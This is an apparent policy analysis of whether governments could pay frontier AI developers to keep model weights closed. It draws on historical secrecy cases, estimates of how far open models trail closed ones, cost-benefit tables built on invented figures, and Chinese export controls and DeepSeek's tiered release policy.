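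Inventors under secrecy orders have trouble proving what they lost, since a secret invention has no sales. Defence agencies argued that if the government was the only possible customer and didn't want the invention, its owner had lost nothing. Under *35 USC 183* (OpenJurist), if the two sides can't agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor has to sue for the rest. Large companies have won more than a million dollars, but mainly for the government's use of their inventions. Two inventors who sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled for $63,000 in 2015.

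Even the government's own experts could wait years to be paid for their inventions. William Friedman, the army's leading cryptologist, made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. The army first considered $25,000 adequate compensation, then accepted $100,000, which Congress awarded in 1956. Four of Friedman's patent applications were still secret in 1980.

Officials can impose these orders because inventors apply to them for patents. An inventor who doesn't want a patent can often just publish. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 made the Act less effective by giving inventors more freedom to publish before they apply. Developers don't need a patent to post weights online, so a similar law for AI would need another way for officials to see a model before its release, such as a compulsory test.

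### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The US government had funded both teams, which submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

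An American advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the papers and in December unanimously recommended that the journals publish them only without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its main reason was that it judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk (*Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*). The board had no legal power over publication (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Under the plan, approved researchers would still get the full details (*A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*). Neither team was offered compensation for withholding the details, and there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

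In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. At the end of a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The American board then looked at revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

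*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. The board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed. One member, Ken Berns, also said redaction could not work in practice, because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them and no agency would take on the job. It is unclear what the board would have done if such a system had existed.

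### How the four cases compare with frontier AI

| Case | Holders of the work | Foreign rivals | Reward for restraint | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two groups with the key result | One of the two was French | A recorded date of discovery | Weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Several American laboratories | Germany and the Soviet Union | A recorded date and an acknowledgement | Until wartime secrecy took over |
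| Cryptography | A few dozen researchers | Researchers abroad could publish | None for submitting a paper | The length of a review |
| Invention secrecy | Usually one owner per order | Most foreign inventors were outside the Act | A right to claim compensation | Renewable each year without limit |
| H5N1 | Two teams | One of the two was Dutch | None | About five months |

Like fission research in 1939, frontier AI has few developers, some of them abroad. Joliot's refusal shows that even a small group can fail to agree, and that one holdout can end an arrangement that nearly everyone else has accepted. Breit succeeded a year later with more laboratories to manage, helped by the war and by the small number of journals that physicists used. The big hosting sites for AI models offer less control than those journals did, because a developer can put weights on its own website.

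The reasons for publishing are less alike. Most of the physicists wanted credit, which a journal could protect by recording the date it received a paper. Meta's commercial gains from open release depend on the weights being public, so a recorded date would not preserve them. Joliot's concern about funding for nuclear power is closer to a commercial motive. A guaranteed grant might have eased that concern, but he would still have distrusted the pact and disliked secrecy. No one offered him such a grant, so his case is only weak evidence of what money could achieve.

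None of the four cases tested a payment agreed in advance for a promise not to publish. The American physicists of 1940 held back valuable work for almost nothing, but a war was under way and most of them shared the cause. A company with shareholders may not do the same. The record of invention secrecy is more useful because it gives a company good reason to distrust any promise to work out compensation later. It also supports fixing the price at the start and placing the money with a third party, as in Tarn's term sheet.

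No one was willing to run a system for giving flu researchers the details the H5N1 board wanted withheld, but a company that sells access to a closed AI model already has most of a comparable system. Hosted access would not satisfy everyone, but it leaves fewer people with a strong reason to oppose keeping the weights closed.

The cases also differ in how easily a restriction could end. Breit told physicists that their papers would eventually appear, while an agency could keep an inventor's work secret for decades by renewing an order every year. Because open models tend to catch up within months, a promise to withhold weights may be useful for less time than many secrecy orders have lasted. If officials could extend Tarn's promise each year on their own judgment, Tarn would have to account for the chance of never publishing.

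## Whether domestic agreements work without an international one

A contract with Tarn binds nobody in China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. The argument for signing it anyway has three premises: a government has more power over its own firms than over other states, few firms can build frontier models, and if those firms keep their weights closed, the public gets dangerous abilities later or not at all. The first two premises hold up fairly well. The third is weaker because the delay ends as soon as an open-weight model from another country can do roughly what the withheld one can.

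### Power at home and the number of developers

The American government can enforce a contract with Tarn but has no similar power over Moonshot AI. Even at home, its power is weaker if courts treat weights as speech, so it might have to pay companies to keep their weights closed. The Chinese government faces fewer obstacles. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by law or otherwise, and infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

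Any company that could soon build a dangerous model is very likely to be American or Chinese. Hedlin cites a count of significant AI models from 2025 in which 59 were American, 35 Chinese, one French and one British, though a significant model need not be a frontier one. The American and Chinese governments could together manage such a small group of companies. An American programme alone would reach only the American companies, which publish their weights less often than the Chinese ones.

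### How many months behind

In July 2026 UK AISI estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. It gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. The institute also tested models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

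The testers did not tune the open models for these tasks, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. They also warned that their result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Later tests suggest that open models did not quickly match that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks but well behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the top open model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind.

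Epoch AI also measures general ability, using a score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. An older model counted as clearly better if it beat the open model in more than 95% of repeated resamplings of the data. By this measure, open models lagged by four months on average. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the older one.

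Epoch AI thinks this may understate the gap, because closed developers don't always release their best models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on the private ones and four to six months on the public ones. Developers may be training their models to suit the public questions.

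These figures measure how long open models take to match the best closed ones. An American agreement would cause a delay that long only if an American firm was about to publish a model as good as the closed leaders. But Meta published Muse Spark Open after it had already launched a stronger family of models. If Tarn sold its model for three months before the planned release, a seven-month lead would have shrunk to four months by the release date, when the promise would first have an effect.

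At least one Chinese open model is already good enough for serious cyberattacks. Browser makers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. American agreements cannot take that ability away from people who already have the weights. Washington has not tried to block the downloads either. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that it was relying on purchasing bans, technical defences and domestic competition instead.

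American restraint can still matter for abilities that no open model has yet, though testers would have to look for them field by field.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

In the four-firm example, an offer of $160 million to each firm closed both Cairn and Tarn at a total cost of $640 million. Suppose that each month without an equal model online avoids $30 million of harm, another invented figure. The offer pays for itself only if foreign substitutes stay away for more than 21 months:

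$640 million ÷ $30 million a month ≈ 21.3 months

If a substitute arrives after four to seven months, the government avoids $120 million to $210 million of harm, so it overpays by at least $430 million.

The smaller offer costs only $180 million, but it is less effective because Tarn refuses it. If Tarn publishes an equal model on the day Cairn would have published, there is no delay, whatever happens in China.

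Better terms would change the result considerably. The government could pay only Cairn and Tarn, which would cost $220 million. It could also use the early-end clause from Tarn's term sheet, which guarantees each firm only the first year's profit, or $60 million. The table shows how late a substitute would have to appear for each offer to break even. The figures for offers with the early-end clause are based on a substitute appearing within the first year.

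| Offer | Cost in millions | Months needed if each avoids $30 million of harm | Months needed if each avoids $60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four firms, paid in full | $640 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| All four firms, early end | $240 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Cairn and Tarn only, paid in full | $220 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Cairn and Tarn only, early end | $120 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

At $30 million a month, the cheapest offer breaks even at four months, which is Epoch AI's average gap for general ability. That leaves no margin for a model already a few months old. The offer also requires officials to know which two firms were going to publish.

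The value of withholding the models for a month is much harder to estimate than the cost of the offer. If withholding them removed a 1% monthly chance of a $10 billion disaster, it would avoid an expected $100 million of harm each month, and even the most expensive offer would break even in about six and a half months. If it avoided only $30 million of harm a month, and users lost $10 million a month by not having the models, the net gain would be $20 million a month and the most expensive offer would take 32 months to break even.

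The break-even point also depends on whose costs are counted. Cairn and Tarn give up only $200 million by not publishing. The other $440 million passes from taxpayers to the firms' owners, so it is a loss to the treasury but not to the country as a whole. If only the firms' sacrifice is counted, the break-even point is under seven months.

### Whether users would turn to Chinese models

Critics of restraint argue that it would change whose models people download without making anyone safer. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* makes this case. Most governments, universities and startups can't build a frontier model, and many don't want to depend on an expensive closed one, so they will adapt whatever open models exist. If American companies stop publishing model weights, those users will choose Chinese models, and China will gain the income and the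 influence over technical standards.

According to Just Security, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, were open. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users.

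However, these figures describe a market in which American companies were free to publish their weights and mostly chose not to. They show that Chinese models are popular, but not how many users would switch to them if American companies promised to keep a few dangerous models closed. A hospital that wants to run a model on its own machines could still download Muse Spark Open. The promise would most affect users who need the strongest open model, and its effect would grow if the danger threshold stayed fixed while every new model crossed it.

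Switching could also make users less safe. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in its comparison. This difference matters more for ordinary users, who will mostly run a model unmodified, than for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can strip the safeguards from an American open model too.

Hedlin proposes that the government commit tens of billions of dollars to American labs that produce open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety, and that some agencies prefer such models when buying. This is nearly the opposite of paying Tarn to stay closed, but the government could do both if the safety standard was the same as the danger line. It would then pay for open models below the line and for promises not to publish models above it. A company close to the line could collect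 either payment, so who ran the tests would matter even more.

### What China has decided so far

At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but Webster points out that in the same speech Xi also asked them to "ensure security and controllability". China has good reasons to keep publishing. Open models put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world, help startups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on American companies' prices. They also suit developers that are short of chips, because others supply the computing power to run them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to restrict open models, since it already controls the domestic internet closely, but thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests might.

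Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks from June and describes options ranging from simple registration to keeping the strongest future models inside China. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) links the talks to concern about what the models could do in cyberattacks. But the leaders of Chinese labs said that nobody in government had pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

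China's draft export controls of 16 October cover 23 AI technologies. They would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Technology that is already public is exempt, which protects Kimi K3. The exemption would not cover Moonshot's next Kimi model before its release, so releasing it might require a licence, though probably a simplified one.

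Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately. Within a week, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. So far, the new system has allowed open releases. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted the draft as a sign that Beijing wanted to show it could stop such releases.

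The public consultation was due to close on 15 November, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). As of early December, the commerce ministry is not known to have issued a final version, so the rules for future open models remain unsettled.

The clearest new limit came from a company, DeepSeek, which published a policy on 3 December that separates approval for online use from approval to release weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will compare each model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It will test the model without the filters that protect its online service.

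| Level | The model's ability in a given area | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed leaders | Measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed leaders | Evidence of a safety margin below the critical danger level, and the committee's approval |

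This resembles the line an American offer would need, because it depends on what people can already download. But the policy is voluntary, and DeepSeek applies it only to itself, so it does not bind Moonshot, Z.ai or Alibaba. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the strongest models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, notes that the committee consists of DeepSeek's own managers and staff, with outside experts only when needed, and doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

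### What governments have agreed with each other

No governments are publicly known to have agreed to limit the release of model weights. The United States and China have agreed that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September they also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents, according to AsiaOne. Officials could use the channel to warn that someone had published a dangerous model, but by then it would be too late to withhold the weights.

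WAICO, a new Chinese-backed organisation, had 29 founding signatories in July, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Society describes WAICO's purpose as building AI infrastructure and skills in poorer countries. Xi presented open source as part of that effort, so WAICO seems more likely to spread open models than to restrain them.

*We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November, set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage. Independent checks could catch a dangerous open model if they took place before release, but the proposal does not commit anyone to withholding weights.

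### Substitute, delay or first step

A domestic agreement could replace an international one only if no foreign developer could match the withheld model while the danger lasted. That is unrealistic for most abilities, since Chinese developers are perhaps half a year behind. It was also unrealistic for fission research in 1939, when one laboratory in Paris could undo the restraint of several others.

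Buying a delay is more plausible. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models. Six months is long enough to fix a lot of software, if the fixes reach users faster than they did in the Firefox test. Biological defences take longer. Delay therefore helps most in cyber defence, although good Chinese substitutes already exist there, and least in biology, where the damage could be greatest. The government would do best to pay for delay month by month, and only if somebody had a plan for using the time.

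The third possibility is that American restraint leads China to match it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing is worth $200 million to each country's firms. Once anyone publishes, each country suffers $30 million of harm a month for a year, or $360 million in total. The table shows each country's result in millions of dollars.

| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
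| **US withholds** | US 0, China 0 | US −360, China −160 |
| **US publishes** | US −160, China −360 | US −160, China −160 |

Both countries do best if both withhold, and neither would then want to publish, because publishing would lose it $160 million. But a country that expects the other to publish will publish too, since withholding would give up $200 million and prevent no harm. Under these assumptions the obstacle is mistrust, and a visible American commitment could help. Each side could also easily see whether the other had published.

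The result changes if openness is worth more to China. At $400 million, China would gain $40 million by publishing even if the United States withheld. American restraint alone would then achieve nothing, and Washington would have to offer China something worth more than $40 million to withhold too. China may well be in this position, given the shortage of chips and the commercial success of its open models, although its fear of cyberattacks could make it more willing to withhold.

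Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate better if it had frontier open models of its own, because both sides would then give up something comparable. An American proposal to limit only Chinese releases would look like an attempt to cripple a competitor. A contract with Tarn would partly solve this problem. Tarn would have a finished model, a planned release date and a signed promise to hold the weights back, so American negotiators could show what their own side had given up. Paying Anthropic to keep Claude's weights closed would not persuade Chinese negotiators, because Anthropic already sells Claude without releasing them.

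DeepSeek's new policy creates a more direct link, probably unintentionally. If Tarn publishes a model better than every other open one at finding software flaws, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model drops to L1 for cyberattacks and needs only the standard procedures. If Tarn withholds its model, the same DeepSeek model may count as L2 and need the committee's approval. American restraint could therefore lead one Chinese company to review its own release more closely, even without a treaty, as long as DeepSeek follows its policy and no other developer publishes a stronger model first.
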